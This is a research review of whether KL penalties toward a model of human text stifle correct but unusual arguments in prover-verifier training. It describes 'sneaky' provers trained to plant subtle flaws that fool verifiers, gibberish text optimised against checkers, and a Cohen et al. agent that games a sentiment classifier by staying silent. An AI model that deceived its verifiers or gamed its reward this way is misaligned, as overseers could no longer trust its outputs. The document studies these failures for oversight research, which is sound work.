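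Rewriting an argument may remove much of the surprise in its wording, but not the surprise of its conclusion. If the reference model gives the true answer with probability p, a prover that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p), however it argues. For an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts, this minimum is 13.8 nats, or a penalty of 1.38 points at β = 0.1. The minimum is much lower for a false answer that most people believe. In either case, the prover reaches the minimum only by arguing exactly as the reference model does when it gives that answer.

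After a sound proof, even a surprising conclusion is easy to predict. A token-by-token score will therefore assign much of the surprise to the steps of the proof, and a filter that scores short windows would flag those steps instead of the conclusion.

Designers can also target wording directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for keeping a model's reasoning in one language. Without this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages during training. The reward kept its language consistent and left its mathematics scores about the same, but its coding scores fell slightly. So even a rule about language alone can reduce performance. Unlike a likelihood score, though, such a rule doesn't directly penalize a model for using a new method or reaching an unexpected answer.

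### A test with grade-school mathematics

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues measured the "legibility tax", their name for the accuracy a prover loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. Their provers and verifiers came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the task was grade-school word problems with known answers. They added about 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT so that the models would have enough practice material. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

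In each round, the team first trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, so they included tricks that had worked against earlier verifiers. The team then trained a new prover against the new verifier and told it at random to be helpful or sneaky.

The reward depended on how a solution's verifier score compared with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a helpful prover's solution scored above average, the prover gained the difference when the solution was correct and lost it when it was incorrect. For a sneaky prover, the signs were reversed. Any solution that scored below average got −1, whether it was correct or not. (A different reward that put correctness first trained less well.)

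Suppose the average score is 2.0. A correct solution that scores 3.5 gives the helpful prover a reward of 1.5, but a correct solution that scores 1.9 gives it −1, which is worse than the −0.5 it gets for an incorrect solution that scores 2.5. The helpful prover therefore has a strong incentive to avoid correct solutions that the verifier gives low scores, even without a naturalness penalty.

To find out whether people could judge the results, the team showed solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid. The contractors couldn't use scratch paper, calculators or the internet, and the team told them to be lenient about language and focus on the mathematics. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. The team excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments.

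OpenAI compared the starting model with a prover trained only for correct answers and with the helpful provers from the game. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives the accuracy as 80% for the prover trained only for correctness and 60% for the helpful provers. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, which implies that the starting model's accuracy was around 40%.

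| Prover | Accuracy | Contractors' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones |
| Trained only for correctness | About 80% | Slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Trained for checkability | About 60% | As good as for the starting model by the end of training |

The prover trained only for correctness began to solve each problem in several ways, so its solutions got longer. Late in training they were mostly unintelligible, though their answers were still right. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where good judgment matters most. Length may explain some of this decline, since 45 seconds is not much time to read a long solution.

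The sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious errors, while its later ones tended to have a single, subtler flaw in otherwise sound work. In a pilot study with ten contractors, people caught fewer of the false solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues treat that result with caution because the contractors saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue could have affected it. But it fits the examples, in which the false solutions became harder to catch even though they were easier to follow.

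The results also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the provers were accurate but hard to read. When it was only a ten-thousandth the size, training became unstable and produced weak provers. The team suspects that such a small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

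### The KL penalty in the experiment

All training runs included a KL penalty toward the starting model, with the same small coefficient. The prover trained only for correctness reached about 80% under that penalty, so the penalty can't explain why the other prover stopped at about 60%. But the rewards had different scales, so the penalty may have been somewhat stronger relative to the reward in one run than in the other. The team would have had to vary the coefficient to measure the penalty's effect.

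There are more likely explanations in the game's design. Its reward penalized correct solutions that the verifier scored as unconvincing. The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single model with different instructions, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round. Finally, the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues write that this may have made their estimate of the tradeoff too pessimistic, and they suggest having a separate model write the explanation.

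*Mitigating Legibility Tax* reports an even larger tax in a similar game with a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The model reached 57.0% accuracy when trained for correctness alone, but only 22.3% when trained as the prover in the game. The paper suggests that one of the main causes may be that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

The penalty also failed to keep solutions readable when the prover was trained only for correctness. A real prover can't make only the correct solutions more likely. It has to raise its accuracy by changing how it solves problems in general, for instance by solving each one several times, and a small penalty does little to discourage that. With a perfectly trained prover, the penalty would have worked however small it was, because the KL optimum leaves the odds between equally rewarded solutions unchanged. The prover's correct solutions would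 look just like the starting model's, only more frequent.

Kirchner and colleagues don't give a value for their coefficient. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* used β = 0.001 for its correctness-only training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At that value, a correct solution can carry up to 1,000 more nats than a wrong one and still be more probable. That is enough for about 340 tokens of gibberish like the optimized documents in *Machine Against the RAG*.

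A penalty that reliably kept solutions natural would thus have to be stronger than the one in this experiment, but it need not rule out unusual honest arguments. If the gibberish runs to 200 tokens, it carries about 580 extra nats, and any β above 0.0017 penalizes it by more than a full point of reward. The honest argument in the earlier worked example, with 30 extra nats, still wins at any β below 0.033. A β between these two values would exclude the gibberish and keep the argument.

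That range disappears if the honest argument is long and the verifier is weak. With 300 extra nats and a reward advantage of only 0.2, β must be below 0.0007 to allow the argument, and a penalty that small doesn't exclude the gibberish.

Even a strong penalty on improbable text may not make solutions legible, because some unreadable text is predictable. In the run with the smallest verifier, one solution to the ages problem contained repeated promises to introduce "some useful notations" and "some useful concepts", and ended by giving the father's age as 385 dollars. After the first few repetitions, each token in such a passage may be very predictable.

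### Evidence from other tasks

The experiment used only one dataset, and its problems were easy. Both the reward and the verifier's training required known answers. The contractors could presumably have solved most of the problems themselves with more time, so the 45-second limit was a substitute for a real gap in ability. Every problem had a familiar correct solution, and no solution went beyond human competence, so the experiment couldn't test whether training suppresses a correct argument that no person would have written.

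In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks and rewarded only correct answers. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked a stronger model to work it out from the rest, once with the original question and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

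Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks where the final reasoning was vague and had little influence on the answer, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that was sufficient and that influenced the answer, both qualities improved and accuracy matched that of correctness-only training. But their test didn't include a sneaky prover, so it doesn't show that the reasoning had become checkable when a prover is trying to deceive the verifier.

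Roytburg and colleagues compared 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave small models the first part of a stronger model's correct reasoning and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, came first.

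Three reward models also scored the reasoning. Among correct solutions, their scores had almost no relation to how useful the reasoning was to a weaker model. A prover trained on such scores would have little incentive to make its correct arguments easier for a weaker reader to use.

On competition mathematics, small monitors were best at judging the models with the most useful reasoning. When they called that reasoning wrong, they were more often right. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the team accounted for length. The team thinks the monitors lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, since a small model can recheck a calculation from the text but can't confirm a fact it doesn't know.

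## Are correct arguments beyond human competence unlikely under a model of human text?

No known study has tested the first premise directly, by collecting correct arguments beyond human competence and scoring them with a model of human text. The closest evidence comes from surprising scientific papers, board games and models trained on old books, and some of it goes against the premise.

### Longer arguments, new combinations and new concepts

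Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have. They name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. In an argument, these would appear as a very long chain of ordinary steps, a new combination of known ideas, or a new concept.

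Surprise adds up over a long calculation even when every step looks natural, because a reference model is rarely quite sure of the next step. If it gives each correct step a probability of 99.9%, the total surprise over ten thousand steps is about 10 nats. At 90%, the total is about 1,050 nats, and a reward gap of 1 outweighs the penalty only if β is below 0.001.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. That is more than any human could digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Even if each line added only a thousandth of a nat of surprisal, the total would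 be 17,000 nats.

A new combination of known ideas may be surprising only at the point where the ideas are combined. Futurism's *Mathematicians Claim Significant Discovery Using ChatGPT* describes how an amateur, by asking GPT-5.4, solved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution used a well-known formula that nobody had thought to apply to that problem. The mathematician Terence Tao said that earlier researchers had all started with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

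Suppose a reference model trained on those researchers' work starts the standard way 999 times in 1,000 and the better way once. The better start then has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, and the rest of the proof may be routine. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that start is about 0.69, so the argument still wins if its reward is higher by 1.

A new concept probably costs more, because the text has to define something that nobody has written about and then keep using it.

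It is hard to say how many superhuman arguments need a new concept. Months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao said he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, as quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version mostly combined things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thinks the full proof has "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the full proof is conceptually new.

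Schut and colleagues found ideas in AlphaZero that four grandmasters were able to learn from. These ideas often combined familiar chess concepts in ways that break with human principles. If superhuman arguments are usually like this, many will be only moderately improbable under a model of human text.

But AI's successes so far may understate how unlikely correct arguments can be under a model of human text. Language models start from human text, so they will tend to find the arguments easiest to reach from there. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best system solved 3% and the others solved none. The remaining problems may need stranger arguments, or just longer ones.

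### Move 37

One superhuman choice comes with a probability estimate. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo astonished commentators with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move, which is a surprise of 9.2 nats.

AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, much as a reference model learns from human text. Suppose it had received a reward of 1 for winning and a KL penalty for departing from human play, and that the human model was nearly certain to choose the ordinary alternative to move 37. At β = 0.1, move 37 would have had to raise the chance of winning by 92 percentage points to be as likely as that alternative. At β = 0.01, it would have needed to raise it by only about 9 points.

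Two games later, Lee played a move to which Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* also assigned a probability of one in ten thousand, and it helped him win. So a very good human occasionally makes a move with a surprise of 9 nats. A move is also much simpler than an argument. AlphaGo didn't have to explain move 37 to anyone, and the explanation might have been more or less surprising than the move.

### Papers that surprise experts

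The largest body of evidence for the premise comes from science. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five open language models to measure the perplexity of more than two million paper abstracts. They included only papers published after each model's training data ended, so that memorization couldn't explain a low perplexity.

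They also asked 11 scientists from different fields to nominate papers that had and had not surprised them, and received 33 surprising papers and 20 unsurprising ones. The table gives each group's average perplexity under four of the models. The last column roughly converts the ratio of the two averages into nats.

| Model | Surprising papers | Unsurprising papers | Extra surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
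| OLMo-1B | 21.80 | 13.12 | 0.51 nats |
| OLMo-7B | 16.22 | 10.38 | 0.45 nats |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 15.59 | 10.91 | 0.36 nats |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.20 | 9.63 | 0.32 nats |

Over 600 tokens, even the smallest of these differences is about 190 nats, so a reward gap of 1 would outweigh the penalty only if β were about 0.005 or less. A prover's penalty would probably be smaller. The nominated papers were on different subjects, and an abstract about an obscure subject is hard to predict even if its finding is ordinary. A reference model that scores a prover's argument is given the problem first, so the subject doesn't make the argument harder to predict.

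Some of the surprise could also come from wording. To check this, Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 paper abstracts. Perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, so a few unusual words don't explain the results. But ten synonyms are a small change, since the abstract keeps its sentence structure and style.

Larger changes of style do matter. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had Claude rewrite questions from a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66% to 54%, while that of their own model, trained only on text from 1700 to 1913, rose from 36% to 40%. The rewriting may have changed the questions' difficulty a little, but that wouldn't explain why one model got worse and the other improved.

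High perplexity is also a poor indicator of a paper's quality. In the natural and social sciences, papers with high perplexity were more common in both the most and the least prestigious 5% of journals. Under Llama-3-8B, average perplexity was 12.25 for papers connected with *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024, 11.99 for papers that were later retracted, and 9.19 for all papers. A cut-off strict enough to remove most of the retracted papers would therefore also remove many of the celebrated ones.

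Reviewers' ratings hardly help to separate them. Across 8,005 conference papers, the average rating rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in ratings.

In the arts and humanities, the pattern was reversed. Papers with higher perplexity appeared less often in top journals and more often in the least prestigious ones, and they had fewer citations. Zhang and Evans conclude that science rewards surprise but the humanities don't. Perplexity may instead measure something different in those fields, such as an unusual prose style.

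These results support the premise only indirectly, because an abstract states the conclusion and names the method but leaves out most of the argument's steps, which would be the longest part of a prover's text. Zhang and Evans add that a breakthrough in experimental technique or data may have an ordinary abstract. The study shows that findings which surprise experts tend to be harder for a model to predict, but because people wrote about these findings in the usual way, it can't show how much harder a superhuman argument would be to predict.

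### When the truth is more likely

A neuroscience test provides evidence to the contrary. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from a 2023 volume of a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a different result. For example, the second version might say that activity in a brain region decreased instead of increasing, but it was still coherent. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

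This method picked the real finding 81.4% of the time on average. The 171 human experts scored 63.4%, or 66.2% when the team counted only the most knowledgeable fifth for each question. The team looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. The models also did no better on papers from early in the year, which were more likely to have been online before training ended.

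This comparison is closer to a prover's situation than the one between surprising and unsurprising papers, because both versions describe the same experiment. The true version was less surprising in about four cases out of five. In those cases, a KL penalty would favor the true version and could even correct for a verifier's mistake. For example, if the verifier scores the false version 0.2 higher but the true version has 10 fewer nats of surprisal, the true version gets the higher total reward at any β above 0.02.

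So the two studies are compatible, because a surprising paper can be hard to predict even though a false version of it is harder.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the result, without the background and methods. So even an unexpected result seems to become easier to predict once the text has described how the researchers reached it.

Tasks that are hard for experts are not necessarily hard for a language model. The correlation between difficulty for experts and difficulty for models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text that ran backwards, and they also did very well on the neuroscience test. A text can therefore be probable under a reference model for reasons that have little to do with how familiar it seems to people.

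The test is still much easier than what a prover faces. Its false versions were small edits of true abstracts, whereas a sneaky prover could search for the most plausible false argument. Every finding came from ordinary research that people planned and carried out. In the remaining fifth of cases, the penalty would have favored the false result. Those cases presumably include the findings that conflicted most with earlier work, which matter most for the premise.

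### Why an open-minded imitator leaves room for novelty

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some new behavior to incur only a small naturalness penalty. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that an ideal imitator of people must assign non-negligible probability to simple behavior in novel situations.

The imitator considers every hypothesis a computer could run about how people behave. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its shortest program. The proof works roughly like this:

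1. Take any hypothesis that fits the human record so far.
2. Add an exception: if a certain event ever happens, stop behaving like a human and follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. Because the event has never happened, both versions have made exactly the same predictions. The evidence can't separate them, so the new version loses weight only for its extra code.
4. Do the same for every hypothesis. If the exception takes k bits of code, at least a 1/2ᵏ share of the imitator's total weight expects the new policy once the event happens.

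The surprise of switching to the new policy is then at most k × ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit, paid once.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The event and the reward must both be simple to describe, and so must a number that the code has to include, which depends on the target reward and the imitator's own predictions. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

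If the exception took 500 bits, the limit would be about 350 nats. That is very little over all the actions of a system that runs for years, but for a single argument with a reward gap of 1, it would require β below 0.003.

The ideal imitator also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters a lot for honest arguments. "Search for a proof of this statement and print it" is a short program, so the ideal imitator's penalty on the resulting proof could be fairly small, even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. A real language model has limited computation per token and can't run the search. In the sum-of-squares proof, a short program may compute all the coefficients from the polynomial, but a model that can't do the calculation still has to guess the digits. The theorem is therefore a better guide to new behavior that is easy to recognize than to results that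 are hard to compute.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, and rewarded it when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They set a fixed KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of using the usual penalty.

The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the student's empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more empty replies into the conversation.

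With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can be certain to do something that the reference model would do once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a human teacher would stay silent even that often, so the reference model was more likely to stay silent than the people it imitated. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

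An honest prover might benefit from the same pattern, since switching to an unfamiliar notation or line of reasoning would incur a large penalty at the start and a small one from then on. But the experiment showed this only with an exploit, and the theorem does not distinguish between honest and dishonest novelty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that closes this gap. It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, instead of averaging over its hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help.

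If the true description of human behavior is among the leading hypotheses, this imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than a human would have of taking it, so a KL limit based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the humans themselves. The system should also ask for help less and less often, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time.

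This is the worst possible reference for unusual honest arguments. If any leading hypothesis assigns zero probability to a person writing a certain argument, the reference does too, and no value of β can make up for that. The prover could then only ask a human for help, and the human might not know the argument. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves, but they still expect "decently-superhuman performance". No one has tested this, because there is no practical way yet to build the imitator.

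An open-minded reference therefore allows simple exploits as well as simple new arguments, while a pessimistic one can exclude both. The first premise is nearly true by design for the pessimistic reference, but much less certain for the open-minded one.

### Which model, and from when

With ordinary language models, too, the answer depends on which model the designer picks. In Zhang and Evans's results, the extra surprisal of surprising papers fell from 0.51 nats per token under OLMo-1B to 0.45 under a larger OLMo model. But the models ranked papers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93. A stronger reference model may therefore reduce the penalty on unusual work without changing which work it scores as unusual.

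Further training can matter as much as size. Luo and colleagues found that models tuned for conversation did worse on the neuroscience test than the original versions, and that extra training on neuroscience papers improved a model's results. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) found that small models trained only on neuroscience text also reached expert level on the same test. The usual reference model for a KL penalty is the prover's starting point, which may already have been tuned for conversation. A designer who wants likelihood to track the truth might do better with a reference model that was trained on the subject but not tuned for conversation.

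How likely a text is under a model also depends on the date of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, then measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* reports a similar rise for three historical models on 2,344 events. Under a modern model, surprise stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades.

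An argument that is improbable under this year's reference model may be ordinary under next year's, once people have written about it. If the designer never updates the model, the penalty still applies to later discoveries after they become well known. Updating the model removes the penalty on those discoveries, but not on ones people haven't yet written about.

These measurements don't isolate new ideas very well, though. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840. Surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the training text for that period stop in 1820. Other models of older text also showed a rise, whether or not their data ended in 1840. The results also depended on transcription details, such as variant characters and punctuation. An argument could similarly score badly because its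 subject is rare in the training text or its notation follows a different convention.

Updating can even make some correct text less likely. *Chronologic* (2026) tested models on questions about the past and found that those trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance at recognizing authentic period answers. The answers were long enough for style to determine their likelihood, and the models gave modern-sounding ones higher probability.

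Newer reference models have also been trained on more AI-written text. A reference trained on many machine-written proofs would assign higher probability to their style and methods, which would lower the penalty on honest arguments in that style, and also on exploits written the same way. No known study measures the size of this effect, but AI feedback can change which styles a model produces by default. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge their model's answers during training, and one early version came out "speaking in listicles" even though it was built entirely on text from before 1931.

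### Before and after the definitions

A reference model's probabilities also depend on the text in its prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades later, and asked them to write new functions. With 100 attempts per problem, the models sometimes succeeded. One model, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

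A correct program that turns up once in 100 attempts has a surprisal of about 4.6 nats. Without the examples, a model of pre-1931 text would have been very unlikely to produce Python. The method has clear limits. Every success was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples, and modern models did far better.

The order of the text therefore matters when an argument introduces a new concept. Suppose the argument carries 300 extra nats if it uses new terms without explaining them. Defining the terms at the beginning adds 40 nats but reduces the original 300 to 60, because the model can then predict how the terms will be used. The total falls to 100 nats, and for a reward gap of 1, the highest β at which the argument wins rises from 0.0033 to 0.01.

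A designer could go further and leave the definition out of the score. The penalty would then apply to only 60 nats, and β could be as high as 0.017. But the prover chooses what goes into the definition, so it could "define" a long string of gibberish that fools the verifier and then repeat the string in the argument, where the reference model would assign it a high probability. To prevent this, the definitions have to count toward the score, or someone other than the prover has to approve them first.

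## Does the penalty stop a prover from finding and giving such arguments?

A prover that has found an unusual honest argument may not give it, because a familiar argument can get a higher reward after the KL penalty. A prover may also never find such an argument. It usually starts training as a copy of the reference model, so even without a penalty it would rarely write anything improbable under that model.

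### What a prover never writes, training cannot reward

At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.03 is enough to justify giving an argument with 30 extra nats, but finding that argument is much harder than giving it.

GRPO has the model write several solutions to the same problem, often eight, and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Training then makes solutions that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the solutions are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer.

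Even a very long training run makes few attempts at each problem. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 3,000 steps, with a batch size of 256 and eight solutions per problem. If each batch held 256 problems, the model wrote about 6 million solutions, or about 360 per problem. An argument with a surprise of 10 nats would have a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once, unless training on other problems made it more likely.

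With a reward gap of 1, a KL penalty rules out arguments beyond 10 nats only if β is at least 0.1. When β is much smaller, arguments become too unusual for a prover to find long before they are unusual enough for the penalty to outweigh the reward gap.

### Long additions and a few decisive characters

A penalty can also interfere with the search. A prover may occasionally write the right step, but the penalty can lower that step's probability again before enough successes build up. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, observed something like this in a very small language model, an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

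They first taught the model to add numbers of up to N digits, showing its work in a fixed format. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. They gave it no worked examples for the longer numbers, so it had to learn by trial and error which of its usual steps no longer worked.

Success depended on a few characters. In one example, a model that had learned numbers of up to three digits had to add two four-digit numbers. When copying the digits from one line of working to the next, it tended to leave one out, as if the numbers had only three. Another model, which had learned up to five digits, closed a bracket where it should have written a comma and gone on to the sixth digit. The team calls these characters critical tokens. The model was much less certain about them than about the rest of its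 working, and whenever it got one wrong, its final answer was wrong too.

To test the penalty, Vassoyan and colleagues took a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and trained it on eight-digit numbers. Before this training, it solved 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers. With the standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at a critical token often rose and then fell back to where it had started. The researchers think the penalty probably caused this.

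Their alternative weights the penalty at each token by how certain the reference model is at that point. Certainty is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token, and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. The training program raises this certainty to the 150th power and multiplies the usual penalty by the result. At a certainty of 0.999, 86% of the penalty remains. At 0.99, 22% remains, and at 0.95, less than 0.1% does. The model can therefore experiment almost freely where the reference model is unsure, but the penalty still applies when it departs from working that the reference model is sure about.

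With the weighted penalty, the model got better at eight-digit addition, and its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose and stayed high. The size of the improvement is less clear, because Vassoyan and colleagues describe a significant advantage in their main results but only a slight one, with wide margins of error, in a further comparison that averages nine runs for each setting.

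The standard penalty in this experiment was also very strong, with a coefficient of 5. If that coefficient works like β in the earlier formula, a reward of 1 would justify a departure of only 0.2 nats. So the experiment is evidence that a strong penalty can undo what a model has discovered, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a coefficient thousands of times smaller.

The weighting fails where the reference model is confidently wrong, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't address overconfidence. In the earlier Erdős example, the reference model chooses the better start once in 1,000 times. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its certainty there is about 0.9993, so 90% of the penalty on the better start remains. If the model were evenly split between two starts, almost none would remain. The weighting therefore reduces the penalty least for arguments that go against a universal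 habit, which are among those people are most likely to have missed.

Scaling the penalty by the reference model's certainty could also help exploits. After a few tokens of gibberish, the reference model becomes much less certain about what comes next, so the rest of the gibberish incurs almost no penalty. This wasn't a problem for Vassoyan and colleagues, because their reward depended only on whether the sum was right. In a game with a learned verifier, it could defeat the purpose of the penalty.

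### Rare words that the reward removes

Training can eliminate useful rare steps even without a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues studied what they call reasoning sparks, words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" that often open a new line of reasoning. The models used these words often before reinforcement learning. During ordinary GRPO training, they gradually stopped using them where they were improbable, and wrote "wait" mainly where they already assigned it a high probability.

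The team blames the reward, because valuable rare tokens appear far more often in failed solutions than in successful ones, and each failure makes all the tokens in that solution less likely. A KL penalty toward the starting model might even have helped preserve these tokens a little, since that model still used them freely.

Encouraging randomness indiscriminately reduced accuracy. With a bonus for spreading probability more evenly over possible tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.4% without the bonus. The bonus also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common in the model's mathematical reasoning.

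However, among tokens to which the model gave a probability below 10%, the useful ones were on average more probable than the irrelevant ones throughout training. A likelihood score can therefore help separate useful novelty from noise, although their scores overlap.

Huang and colleagues used this difference to design a selective penalty. It compares the prover with a filtered copy of its own current distribution, not with a fixed model of human text. The copy leaves out every token whose probability is less than 2% of the most likely token's, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The penalty applies only to tokens that are among the least probable in the batch (the lowest 1% for the smaller model), remain in the copy, and appear in a solution with a below-average reward. It discourages the prover from dropping these tokens.

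The 14-billion-parameter model reached 60.17% with this penalty, 2.66 percentage points above the best competing method and 2.74 above ordinary GRPO. The larger model reached 52.54%, about one point above the best competitor. These are each method's best scores during training. When the team removed the filter, so that the penalty also protected the least probable tokens, training collapsed.

A KL penalty can thus preserve exploration if it has the right target, but the filter limits how unusual a protected step can be. A token at the cutoff, 2% of the most likely token's probability, has 3.9 nats more surprise than that token. The better start in the Erdős example has 6.9 nats more than the standard start, so it would count as noise. The words the team protected are also ordinary signs of hesitation, which may lead to an unusual argument but aren't unusual ideas themselves.

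### Correct answers gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured how training changes the set of answers a model can reach. They gave the same problems to models before and after RLVR, with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and at least 1,024 at each of the others. They counted a correct answer as gained if only the trained model found it, and as lost if only the original, or base, model did.

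| Trained model | Found by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model in the table lost more answers than it gained, although training made it more accurate on a single attempt. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ProRL training raised accuracy per attempt from 31% to 46%. But with 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 28 problems and the trained model solved 25.

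ProRL trained its prover with a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with a newer version of the prover. The penalty therefore never tied the prover to its starting point for long, yet the prover still stopped giving some answers it had given before.

To test whether the training method was responsible, Wu and colleagues trained one base model in two ways on the same data. After supervised training, in which the model imitates example solutions, it gained 101 answers across six mathematics benchmarks and lost 50. After reinforcement learning with a recipe called DAPO, it gained 48 and lost 112. This fits the idea that a model has trouble discovering what it never samples, since the example solutions can contain steps the model would not have written.

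These counts measure lost arguments imperfectly. Wu and colleagues group together all solutions with the same correct answer, so a model that drops a rare argument but keeps a familiar one for the same answer shows no loss. But a model that makes thousands of attempts can also reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, so some of the lost answers may never have had a sound argument behind them. Even 8,192 attempts will usually find only answers with a surprise of up to about 9 nats, so the study can't show what happens to much rarer answers.

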